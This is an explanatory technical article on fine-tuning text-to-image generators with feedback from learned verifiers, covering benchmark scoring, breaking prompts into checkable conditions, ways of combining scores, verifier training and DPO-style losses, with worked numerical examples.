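# Fine-tuning image generators continually on a learned verifier's structured feedback

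## What does it mean for one model to check another model's images?

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Generators often get details wrong even when they get the general subject of a prompt right. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, give the example "three red circles to the left of two blue squares", for which generators draw the wrong counts, colours or positions. Generators fail more often as a prompt combines more requirements. One remedy is to have a second model, the verifier, check each image against its prompt, and to train the generator on the results. The training is continual if it goes on while new prompts arrive, so that the generator's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) keep changing during use.

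An image can fail the prompt about circles and squares in several ways. The squares may be missing, or there may be four circles. The colours may be on the wrong shapes. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) calls this swapping and distinguishes it from leakage, where a colour appears on the background. Or every shape may be present in the right number and colour, with the circles on the wrong side. All these faults reduce compositional faithfulness, which is how well an image gets the objects, counts, attributes and relations in its prompt right together. Including each element is not enough, because the elements must also be combined correctly. A picture of blue circles and red squares contains every colour and shape in the prompt, so a measure of general resemblance between picture and text may barely reflect the mistake.

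### How generators make images, and what fine-tuning changes

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real image $x_0$, in an amount that depends on a timestep $t$, to give $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about fifty steps. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computation. Different starting noise produces different pictures for the same prompt, which a verifier can then compare.

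Flow-matching generators also turn noise into an image, but their network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the picture should change at each moment. In the variant called rectified flow, a straight line connects each training image $x_0$ to noise $\epsilon$, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns the line's slope, $\epsilon-x_0$. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities backward in small steps to reach an image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both tested in *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), belong to this family.

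An autoregressive generator, such as the original DALL-E (2021), builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. An encoder first converts training images into sequences of tokens, each standing for one entry in a fixed codebook of visual patterns. The network learns to predict the next token from the prompt and the tokens before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* that computing the probability of a diffusion model's image would require summing over every possible path from noise to that image, which is infeasible in practice.

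Image generators of every type acquire their general ability by training on a very large collection of captioned images. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that adjusts the existing weights for a narrower purpose. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter restricts this adjustment. The original weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, $A$ of size $d\times r$ and $B$ of size $r\times k$, whose product is added to the original, giving $W' = W + AB$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and $r=8$, the adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in $W$. Removing the adapter restores the original generator, but while it is in place it can affect every image, including those for prompts not used in training.

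### Who or what does the judging

Researchers test all other judges against human annotators, who are slow. For their benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images, five for each image. Each annotation took one to two minutes, and the total cost was $3,600, or three dollars an image. That is affordable once, but harder to sustain for a generator that updates after every 32 prompts, as in some runs of the SuperIntelliAgent system that Lin, Pan and colleagues describe in *Towards Continuous Intelligence Growth* (2025). At the same rate, judging one image per prompt would take roughly three to five hours of labour before each update. More annotators would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. The labels also become outdated, because each update changes what the generator draws. Annotators don't always agree either. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image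 Reward Modeling* (2026) cites agreement between them as low as 73 per cent.

A preference model replaces the annotator with a network that has learned from past human choices. It is trained on pairs of images for the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Human Preference Score v2 model, for instance, learned from 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs, according to *Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Given a new image and its prompt, a preference model returns a single number almost at once. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this number blends beauty, realism and fit with the text. A low score for the circles and squares therefore does not show whether the count was wrong or the picture was merely ugly.

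A verifier works on conditions, a condition being one checkable requirement taken from the prompt. Most learned verifiers are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. From the prompt about circles and squares, a verifier could derive seven conditions:

- there are circles;
- there are three circles;
- the circles are red;
- there are squares;
- there are two squares;
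- the squares are blue;
- the circles are to the left of the squares.

Structured feedback gives a result for each condition, often with a written critique or a marked region of the image. These results can be condensed into one result for the whole image, either a binary verdict (pass or fail) or a graded score, which is usually the share of conditions satisfied. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) uses this average, $S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(q_k,y)$, where $J$ is 1 if image $y$ satisfies sub-question $q_k$ and 0 if it does not. An image with four red circles and everything else correct scores 6/7, and one with swapped colours scores 5/7. The graded score therefore distinguishes two images that would both fail on the binary verdict, but the itemised results are needed to identify what is wrong with each.

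Program verifiers use fixed code instead of a learned model. Li and colleagues' code selects pixels by colour, groups neighbouring pixels into objects and classifies each object as a circle, square or triangle from its outline. To check that the circles are to the left of the squares, it subtracts the circles' average horizontal position from the squares' and compares the difference $\delta$ with a required margin $m$. The condition passes if $\delta\ge m$. A smaller positive difference earns partial credit of $\delta/m$, and the image earns nothing if the circles are level with the squares or to their right. The same image always receives the same score, and anyone can inspect the rule. However, the code only handles flat shapes in eight colours on a plain background, so it cannot recognise a chicken, for example. Learned verifiers can attempt almost any prompt but may answer wrongly. Rules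 applied to a learned object detector's output still count as a learned verifier, since the detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there before any rule applies.

### Continual learning and its three settings

In continual learning, a model trains on a stream of tasks or data and has to keep what it learned before. In the usual formal version (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Learning for Generative AI*), the model trains on task $t$ with only that task's data, but is then evaluated on every task so far. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new. One common measure is the model's best past score on an old task minus its present score. If a generator once satisfied 80 per cent of counting prompts and satisfies 65 per cent after later training on colours, the forgetting on counting is 15 points.

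Scores may not reflect everything a generator loses during fine-tuning. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) describes blurry or repetitive outputs that no longer reflect the breadth of what the model had learned. *Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* also describes changes to backgrounds and the form of objects that are unrelated to the new training aim. The usual defences are to penalise large changes to the weights or outputs, to give each task its own small module, such as a LoRA adapter, or to keep a replay buffer of earlier training examples for reuse in later updates. A buffer has limited room, so the choice of examples matters.

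Researchers apply the word "continual" to image generators in situations that differ in what changes over time.

When a generator is trained on a stream of new prompts, as in SuperIntelliAgent, the goal is always to satisfy the verifier. The generator may get worse at the kinds of prompt it saw early in training, or at kinds it never saw.

*Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* studies a generator whose reward changes over time. The generator must first produce more attractive images, then images that match human preferences, then images that compress well. Each objective $t$ has its own reward function $R_t$ and its own pair of LoRA matrices. The earlier pairs stay frozen, so a layer with original weights $W$ and input $x$ computes $Wx+\sum_{i\le t}A_iB_ix$. Forgetting here means both getting worse at earlier objectives and losing general quality, including the match between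 image and text.

The self-play method of Yuan and colleagues trains a generator in repeated rounds on a fixed collection of prompts and images. In each round, the current generator produces images for the prompts, and training moves the next version towards the collected images and away from the generated ones. The method uses no verifier, though a similar loop could use one to choose the better images. The more obvious danger is that the generator fits this one collection ever more closely, since strictly speaking it has no older task to forget.

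Evidence from one of these settings applies only weakly to another. A generator that holds up through several rounds on one collection hasn't been tested on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and using separate adapters for separate objectives requires clear boundaries between tasks, which a stream of user prompts seldom has. Much of the work on continual learning for diffusion models also addresses a different problem. The typical task in the survey by Guo and colleagues is to add a user's own concepts, such as a particular dog, one after another from three to five photographs each. *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation* (2026) is a recent example. Such work provides a good deal of evidence about how weights interfere with one another, but little about learning from a verifier's judgements.

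### How the main benchmarks score an image

Most of the numbers in this field come from three benchmarks. Each uses models to check another model's images, but their rules differ enough that their scores aren't directly comparable.

GenEval, from Ghosh and colleagues, has 553 short prompts in six categories. All of them are templates filled in with object names from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

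| Category | Prompts | What the image must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | One named object |
| Two object | 99 | Two different objects |
| Counting | 80 | Two, three or four of one object |
| Colours | 94 | One object in a given colour |
| Position | 100 | Two objects, one above, below, left or right of the other |
| Attribute binding | 100 | Two objects, each in its own colour |

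In GenEval, the generator makes four images per prompt. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on MS COCO, then finds and outlines the objects. It accepts detections above a confidence of 0.3, or 0.9 for counting, where the lower threshold produces too many spurious boxes. For position, fixed rules compare the centres of the boxes and require a minimum offset. For colour, the procedure crops the image to the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to pick the best-fitting colour name. Each image is marked correct or incorrect, with a description of any errors. The overall score is the average of the six category averages. Human annotators agree with most of these verdicts. Some rules are lenient. Outside the counting category, for example, an image of three books and two laptops satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop".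 Lin and colleagues describe GenEval as a question-answering benchmark, which does not match the original detector-based procedure.

DPG-Bench tests much longer descriptions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it in *ELLA* from 1,065 prompts, averaging 67 words, that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. GPT-4 also broke each prompt into questions and arranged them in a graph, so that an image gets no credit for the colour of an absent object. The generator again makes four images per prompt, and mPLUG-large, a VLM, answers the questions. A prompt's score is the mean over its questions, and the benchmark score is the mean over all prompts. Missing one detail in twenty therefore lowers a prompt's score only slightly, whereas GenEval gives no credit to an image that misses any detail.

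T2I-CompBench exists in two versions. The original, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *T2I-CompBench*, has 6,000 prompts in six sub-categories: colour, shape, texture, spatial relations, non-spatial relations (such as "holding" or "looking at") and complex compositions. T2I-CompBench++ adds counting and three-dimensional relations such as "behind", for 8,000 prompts in all. Each sub-category has 700 training prompts and 300 test prompts, and each kind of skill has its own scorer:

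- For colour, shape and texture, the VLM BLIP answers a separate question for each object, e.g. "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of its probabilities of "yes". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45.
- For positions and counts, an object detector called UniDet locates the objects and fixed rules do the rest, with an added depth estimate for three-dimensional relations. Counting earns partial credit: for "one pear and three knives", an image with one pear and four knives scores 0.75.
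- For non-spatial relations, the score is CLIP's measure of similarity between image and text, and for complex compositions it is an average of the other scorers. Huang and colleagues also test multimodal language models as judges for these two sub-categories.

Scores reported on T2I-CompBench may therefore come from different judges. *ComposeAnything* (2025), for example, replaces the scorer for three-dimensional relations with GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the original depends on outdated models. *CompAlign* (2025) also criticizes the prompts, most of which involve no more than two entities, even in the enlarged version.

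## How does a verifier turn an image into itemised feedback?

Given the prompt "three black keys, four chickens and a fabric blanket", a verifier splits it into conditions, checks each one against the image and combines the answers. If the generator is to try again, the verifier also writes a critique. This method was first used to measure generators rather than train them. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write questions about a prompt and a vision-language model to answer them from the image. The image's score was the share of questions answered as the prompt required. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) kept this procedure but tightened the rules for the questions. Verifiers used in training follow much the same steps, so a badly chosen question now distorts what a generator learns as well as its benchmark score.

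### Splitting the prompt into questions

In TIFA, the language model GPT-3 lists the elements of a prompt, assigns each to one of twelve categories (colour, counting, material and so on) and writes two questions about it. For the word "three" in "a photo of three dogs", one question is whether there are three dogs and the other is how many there are, with the choices one to four. A second language model answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA keeps a question only if both models give the same answer. Hu and colleagues gave 1,000 of the remaining questions to people, who judged only seven unreasonable.

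Questions that are each reasonable can still produce a misleading score together. Two questions about the number of dogs give that number double weight. A question such as "is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two facts, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour. Cho and colleagues therefore require each question to cover a single fact, with no overlaps, and the whole set to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. Their language model first rewrites the prompt as short tuples. An object has one item (keys), an attribute has two (keys, black), and a relation has three (chicken, blanket, on). Each tuple then becomes one yes/no question. For a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5 per cent of these questions covered a single fact and 97.5 per cent were free of duplication, compared with 78.5 and 65.4 per cent of TIFA's.

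The prompt about keys and chickens gives seven conditions, four of which make sense only if another holds:

| Condition | When the verifier asks about it |
|---|---|
| There are keys | Always |
| There are three keys | If there are keys |
| The keys are black | If there are keys |
| There are chickens | Always |
| There are four chickens | If there are chickens |
| There is a blanket | Always |
| The blanket is fabric | If there is a blanket |

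Later verifiers don't always keep to these standards. The instructions in *OmniVerifier-C1* require one clear assertion per question and forbid anything the prompt does not state, but two of the paper's worked examples break these rules. In one, a single question covers both hanging lamps and a pastry case. In the other, the prompt describes a train "ready to welcome passengers", and one of the questions is whether its door is open.

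Longer lists of questions do not solve the problem. When the same verifier scored 200 test samples, its overall scores were off by an average of 0.083 with at most 10 questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longest lists included repeated questions and questions about invented details, such as whether a red apple on a table was round. The best length presumably depends on the prompt, since seven questions already cover everything in the prompt about keys and chickens.

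### Asking the questions in order

Vision-language models can give contradictory answers about the same image. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a model answered that a picture contained no bike, then answered that the stop sign was below the bike. To prevent this, they arrange the questions in a graph, as DPG-Bench does, so that the verifier skips every question that depends on one answered "no", as in the table above. The graph doesn't determine how skipped questions should count toward the score.

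Suppose an image has four chickens and a fabric blanket but no keys. The verifier skips the questions about the keys' number and colour. If skipped questions count as failures, the image scores 4/7, or 0.57. If they are excluded, it scores 4/5, or 0.80. A verifier that ignores the graph asks those two questions anyway. If it wrongly answers that the absent keys are black, the image scores 5/7, or 0.71.

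Cho and colleagues tested all three rules. The answers from their best vision-language model matched those of human raters 73.8 per cent of the time when skipped questions counted as "no", 71.4 per cent when skipped questions were excluded, and 65.2 per cent when the graph was not used. The correlation with people's overall ratings of the images stayed between 0.56 and 0.57.

For ranking finished generators, then, the choice between dropping skipped questions and counting them as failures seems minor, but it matters more in training. An image that shows two white keys and gets everything else right scores 5/7, or 0.71. If skipped questions are dropped, the image without keys scores higher (0.80), so training would reward the generator for leaving out difficult objects. Counting skipped questions as failures removes this incentive, because the image without keys then scores only 0.57.

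### Combining the answers

Verifiers differ in how they answer. The verifier in *OmniVerifier-C1* answers true or false and is instructed not to infer anything that the picture leaves ambiguous. In Lin and colleagues' design for SuperIntelliAgent, the verifier gives each condition $c_i$ a confidence $s_i$ between 0 and 1.

The strictest way to combine the answers is to require every condition to pass. SuperIntelliAgent's design does this by comparing the lowest confidence with a threshold $\tau$, so that an image passes only if $\min_i s_i \ge \tau$. One serious doubt is enough to fail the image, however sure the verifier is about the rest. The mean, or graded score, instead gives partial credit. A system that needs a pass or fail can also set a threshold on the mean, but the strictness of that rule depends on the length of the prompt. With a threshold of 0.95:

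| Conditions met | All must pass | Mean | Mean of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | Pass | 1.00 | Pass |
| 6 of 7 | Fail | 0.86 | Fail |
| 9 of 10 | Fail | 0.90 | Fail |
| 24 of 25 | Fail | 0.96 | Pass |

An image that fails only one of $K$ conditions has a mean score of $1-1/K$, which reaches the 0.95 threshold when $K$ is 20. With 40 or more conditions, an image can fail two and still pass. Long, detailed prompts are therefore the ones where an image can pass with a detail missing, and they are also where a generator is most likely to miss something. Training may then use that image as a positive example.

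The mean also weights all conditions equally. In the example, the keys account for three of the seven conditions and the blanket for two, because the prompt gives both a number and a colour for the keys. A missing blanket therefore lowers the score less than missing keys, even if the user cares more about the blanket.

### Writing the critique

Unlike a score, a critique can specify what the generator should change. For an image with four keys and no blanket, a useful critique would be "remove one key and add a fabric blanket". When the OmniVerifier-C1 verifier checks a single condition, it must briefly explain a "false" answer and leave the explanation blank for a "true" one. In SuperIntelliAgent's design, the verifier writes its critique from the list of conditions and their confidences. The generator then draws a new image from the prompt and the critique, for up to five attempts.

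Lin and colleagues used a looser set-up in their reported experiments. GPT-4o-mini gave each image one score from 0 to 100 with a written rationale, and when the score was low, another model call proposed a better-targeted prompt. The rationale could mention individual conditions, but the reported set-up did not require a separate answer for each, so the results are weak evidence about the design's all-must-pass rule.

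### How much a pass-or-fail verdict hides

*OmniVerifier-C1* argues for graded scores with a short proof. Let $z$ be the number of conditions, out of $K$, that an image satisfies, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the generator produces an image with $z=k$. The graded score is $z/K$. The binary verdict is 1 if $z=K$ and 0 otherwise. For two images drawn independently for the same prompt, the ranking accuracy of a score is the probability that it puts the better image first, given that the two differ in $z$.

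The graded score rises with every extra condition met, so its ranking accuracy is 1. The binary verdict can separate two images only when exactly one of them is perfect. Either image may be the perfect one, so the probability of this is $2q_K(1-q_K)$. The probability that two images have the same $z$ is $\sum_k q_k^2$, and the probability that they differ is therefore $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. Dividing the first result by the second gives the binary verdict's ranking accuracy:

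$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{binary}}=\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K}q_k^2}$$

For example, a generator might satisfy 0, 1, 2 and 3 of a prompt's three conditions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. If two images are drawn independently, the probability that exactly one satisfies all three conditions is $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$. The probability that they satisfy different numbers of conditions is $1-(0.01+0.09+0.16+0.04)=0.70$. The binary verdict therefore orders $0.32/0.70$, or about 46 per cent, of unequal pairs correctly. It ties the other 54 per cent, because both images fail.

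How much information a binary verdict loses depends on how hard the prompt is. If the probabilities of the four possible scores, from lowest to perfect, are 0.30, 0.40, 0.29 and 0.01, the binary verdict ranks only 3 per cent of the pairs of images with different scores. If they are 0, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, it ranks 98 per cent of those pairs, and a graded score adds almost nothing. Graded scores should therefore help most on prompts that the generator can partly satisfy but seldom gets completely right.

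The proof assumes that the questions capture the whole prompt and that every answer is right. It also defines an image's quality as the number of conditions it meets, so the graded score's perfect accuracy follows almost directly. Real verifiers make mistakes. If each answer in the first example is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the graded score orders about 79 per cent of unequal pairs correctly, ties 18 per cent and reverses 3 per cent. The binary verdict orders only 36 per cent correctly, but it reverses fewer, about 1 per cent, because it ties most pairs.

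These errors mainly affect the ranking of close pairs. With the same error rate, the graded score correctly orders 98 per cent of pairs that differ by three conditions but only 71 per cent of those that differ by one. Under the all-must-pass rule, errors also cause correct images to fail more often when the prompt is long. A perfect picture of the keys, chickens and blanket would pass all seven checks only 48 per cent of the time ($0.9^7$).

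Independent errors do less harm than systematic ones because they favour no particular kind of image. If a verifier always accepts dark brown keys as black, running it on more images does not help.

### Training a verifier to answer and explain

A general vision-language model can follow all these steps from written instructions, as GPT-4o-mini did for SuperIntelliAgent's scores. Developers who want more reliable answers train the verifier, usually in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches it to imitate worked examples, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it then produces several responses to the same input, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, compares each response's reward with the group's average. The systems below differ mainly in what they reward.

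*OmniVerifier-C1* starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and fine-tunes it on decompositions produced by the larger model Seed1.8. For reinforcement learning, the paper turns each image and prompt with $K$ conditions into $K+1$ separate exercises. In one exercise, the verifier estimates the overall score $\hat S$ and receives a reward of $1-|\hat S-S^*|$, where $S^*$ is the correct score. In each of the other $K$, it answers a single question and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

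Rewarding the verifier only for its overall score would miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an image wrongly shows four black keys but is otherwise correct, so it deserves 6/7. A verifier that accepts the number of keys but wrongly denies that the blanket is fabric also gives 6/7. It would receive the full reward for the score, even though its critique would lead the generator to change the blanket instead of the keys. The single-question exercises penalise both errors. After both training stages, the verifier agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of 200 single questions, up from 67 per cent for the original model.

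Asking people which of two images they prefer is easier than collecting correct answers to single questions. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such preferences to train the verifier in its image-editing system, Edit-R1. The verifier compares the edited image with the original and splits the instruction into about ten checks, which cover the requested change, the parts that should stay the same, and the general quality of the image. It first learns through supervised training on reasoning that another model has checked point by point, then through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 human preference pairs.

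People compare two images, but the verifier scores one at a time, so Edit-R1 has the verifier reason about each image several times and compares the resulting scores. Suppose the preferred image scores 8, 6 and 5 in three attempts, and the other image scores 7, 5 and 4. The attempt that gave the 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than all three of the other image's scores. The 6 is higher than two of them and gets 2/3, and the 5 is higher than only the 4 and gets 1/3. The rule is reversed for the other image, so an attempt gets a larger reward when more of the preferred image's scores are above its own. Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same image, which makes the reasoning behind the 8 more likely and the reasoning behind the preferred image's 5 less likely.

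This stage raised the larger verifier's agreement with human choices from 75.4 to 82.2 per cent. However, the preferences reward only the final score, not the answers to individual checks, so better agreement does not prove that those answers improved. The final score can also differ from the mean of those answers, because the verifier is instructed to consider how usable the edit is and how hard its faults would be to repair. In one example, an edit changes a garage from modern to Chinese style but also changes the shape of the two cars in it. The edit passes eight of ten checks, and the verifier gives it 7 out of 10. This discretion may bring the score closer to human taste, but it also means that nobody can reconstruct the reward from the itemised answers.

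Feedback can also mark where a fault lies. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier that gives four scores (plausibility, fit with the prompt, beauty and overall quality) and two heatmaps, one showing distorted areas and the other showing areas that do not match the prompt. The verifier draws boxes around suspicious regions and reasons about them before producing its scores and heatmaps. It learned from about 16,000 images on which people had marked faults and given scores. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scores and heatmaps close to the human ones. A further reward favours boxes that cover all the faults, include little else and do not overlap.

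This feedback divides an image by region rather than by condition, which suits some faults better than others. ImageDoctor's heatmaps of distortions had a correlation of 0.57 with human markings, but its heatmaps of mismatches reached only about 0.23, even though its score for fit with the prompt had a correlation of 0.81. One likely reason for the weak mismatch heatmaps is that a missing object has no definite location, so it is unclear which pixels a verifier should mark for a missing blanket, whereas it can mark a fourth key directly.

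*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes to check a verifier's explanations with little compute. The verifier gives a binary verdict and, if the image fails, draws a box around the error. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and offset sideways by 50 pixels, the reward is 5,000/15,000, or one third.

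The alternative was to have the verifier explain the error in words and a second language model judge the explanation. The two versions scored almost the same on a broad test of verifiers, at 0.661 and 0.662 with one base model and 0.671 and 0.670 with another, although the paper's headline finding is that boxes beat text. The main difference was speed. Computing the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per sample for boxes and 20.2 for text, and each training step was about a fifth shorter with boxes. A persuasive but false explanation also cannot raise a reward computed by a fixed formula. However, the formula checks only the location, so a verifier that boxes the keys for having the wrong colour gets the full reward even if the actual fault is their number.

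Zhang and colleagues also found that it is better to reward the verdict and the box separately, an approach that OmniVerifier-C1 later extended to single questions and overall scores. If the box counts only when the verdict is right, a verifier with accuracy $p$ receives useful feedback about its boxes on only a fraction $p$ of the faulty images. The average learning signal shrinks by that factor, and its ratio to the noise shrinks at least as much. Training on the boxes as a separate task avoids this. It raised two models' scores on the same test, from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680. The gains were larger for counting objects, where the first model improved from 0.640 to 0.710, but its accuracy on mazes fell from 0.497 to 0.441.

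## How does the feedback change the generator's weights?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the outputs improve. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased, and every training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Developers must first turn the verifier's answers, such as "three keys: yes" and "four chickens: no", into a loss. They do this in four main ways: by training the generator on the images that pass, on pairs of better and worse images, on rewards computed from the scores, or on the gradient of the score itself.

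### Training on the images that pass

The generator draws several images for each prompt, the verifier judges them, and training applies the ordinary denoising loss to those that pass:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pass}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is 1 if image $x_0$ passes for prompt $c$ and 0 if it fails. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data and a network that can fit it exactly, the generator would stop producing failing images, and every passing image would become more likely by the same factor. If one image in five used to pass, each passing image would become five times as likely.

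The prompts that a generator handles worst supply the least training data. If one image in a hundred passes the verifier, the generator has to produce about a hundred images for each training example, and the other 99 contribute nothing, even if they nearly passed.

Training without the failed images has had mixed results. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of their loss that trains on poor images, rewards collapsed almost at once. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator only on the best image from each group of 24, and it kept improving, though less than with reinforcement learning. The two set-ups also differed in other ways. Zheng and colleagues weighted every image by its score, rather than keeping one per group, and updated the generator that supplied the images after each round. *Flow-GRPO*, in the version that drew fresh images, updated the supplying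 generator only every 40 steps. Training on successes alone can therefore work, but its stability may depend on such details.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also makes use of failures. For each prompt it needs a pair of images, a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$, which a verifier can supply by scoring both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. They start from the aim of earning a high reward $r$ while staying close to a fixed copy of the original model, called the reference. For a generator, this aim is:

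$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's distribution of images has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the reference's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(c)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

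$$r(x_0,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, which is a sum over all possible images, but it is the same for both images in a pair. In the Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability that the winner beats the loser depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(c)$ cancels. That probability is $\sigma(r^w-r^l)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Choosing the weights that make the observed preferences most probable then means minimising:

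$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)$$

These probabilities are infeasible to compute for a diffusion model, but Wallace and colleagues found a way round this in Diffusion-DPO (2024). *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out the derivation:

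1. Replace the probability of an image with the probability of a whole path from noise to that image, which is a product of the probabilities of its steps. The loss then contains an average over the paths that could have ended in the image.
2. Move that average outside $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the move can only raise the value. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss, and can do so with one random timestep at a time.
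3. Replace the generator's own paths to the image, which are unknown, with the noising process used in ordinary training.
4. Replace probabilities with errors. Each denoising step draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the network's prediction, and the logarithm of that distribution falls with the squared distance from the centre.

Denoising error can thus stand in for likelihood. Roughly, a generator that readily produces an image can also recover it accurately from a noisy version. Writing $e_\theta(x)=\tfrac12\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$ for the error, and letting $\beta$ absorb some constants, the loss becomes:

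$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad m=\big[e_\theta(x^w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)\big]-\big[e_\theta(x^l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is negative when the generator has improved on the reference more for the winner than for the loser. The same formula works for flow-matching generators when the error in velocity replaces the error in noise.

### What the reference and the logistic function do

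The gradient of this loss shows what each part contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta e_\theta(x^w)-\nabla_\theta e_\theta(x^l)\big]$$

The bracket directs the update toward a lower error on the winner and a higher error on the loser. The reference's errors don't appear in the bracket because its weights never change. They affect only the logistic factor $\sigma(\beta m)$, which sets the strength of the update. This factor shrinks as the generator learns a pair, with progress measured from the reference.

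Suppose the winner is a crowded picture with a denoising error of 0.30, and the loser is a plain one with an error of 0.20. At the start of training the generator is identical to the reference, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the strength $\sigma(\beta m)$ is 0.5. After some training the errors are 0.29 and 0.21. The margin is −0.02 and, with $\beta=100$, the strength has dropped to 0.12. Without the reference, the margin would be $0.29-0.21=0.08$ and the strength would be almost 1, merely because crowded pictures are harder to denoise.

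Dropping the logistic function as well leaves the difference of two errors, $e_\theta(x^w)-e_\theta(x^l)$. The loss then weights every pair equally throughout training. It also has no lower limit, because the loser's error can grow indefinitely. If the winner's error rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.90, the loss falls from 0.10 to −0.40, even though the generator has become worse at denoising both images. Rafailov and colleagues reported that language models could degenerate when trained without the logistic weighting. This matters for SuperIntelliAgent, which uses its own version of the DPO loss.

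Raising the loser's error can harm the winner because the same weights process both images, which often look alike. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, calculate the effect for a small step of size $\eta$. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two errors, the winner's error changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$ and the winner's error rises.

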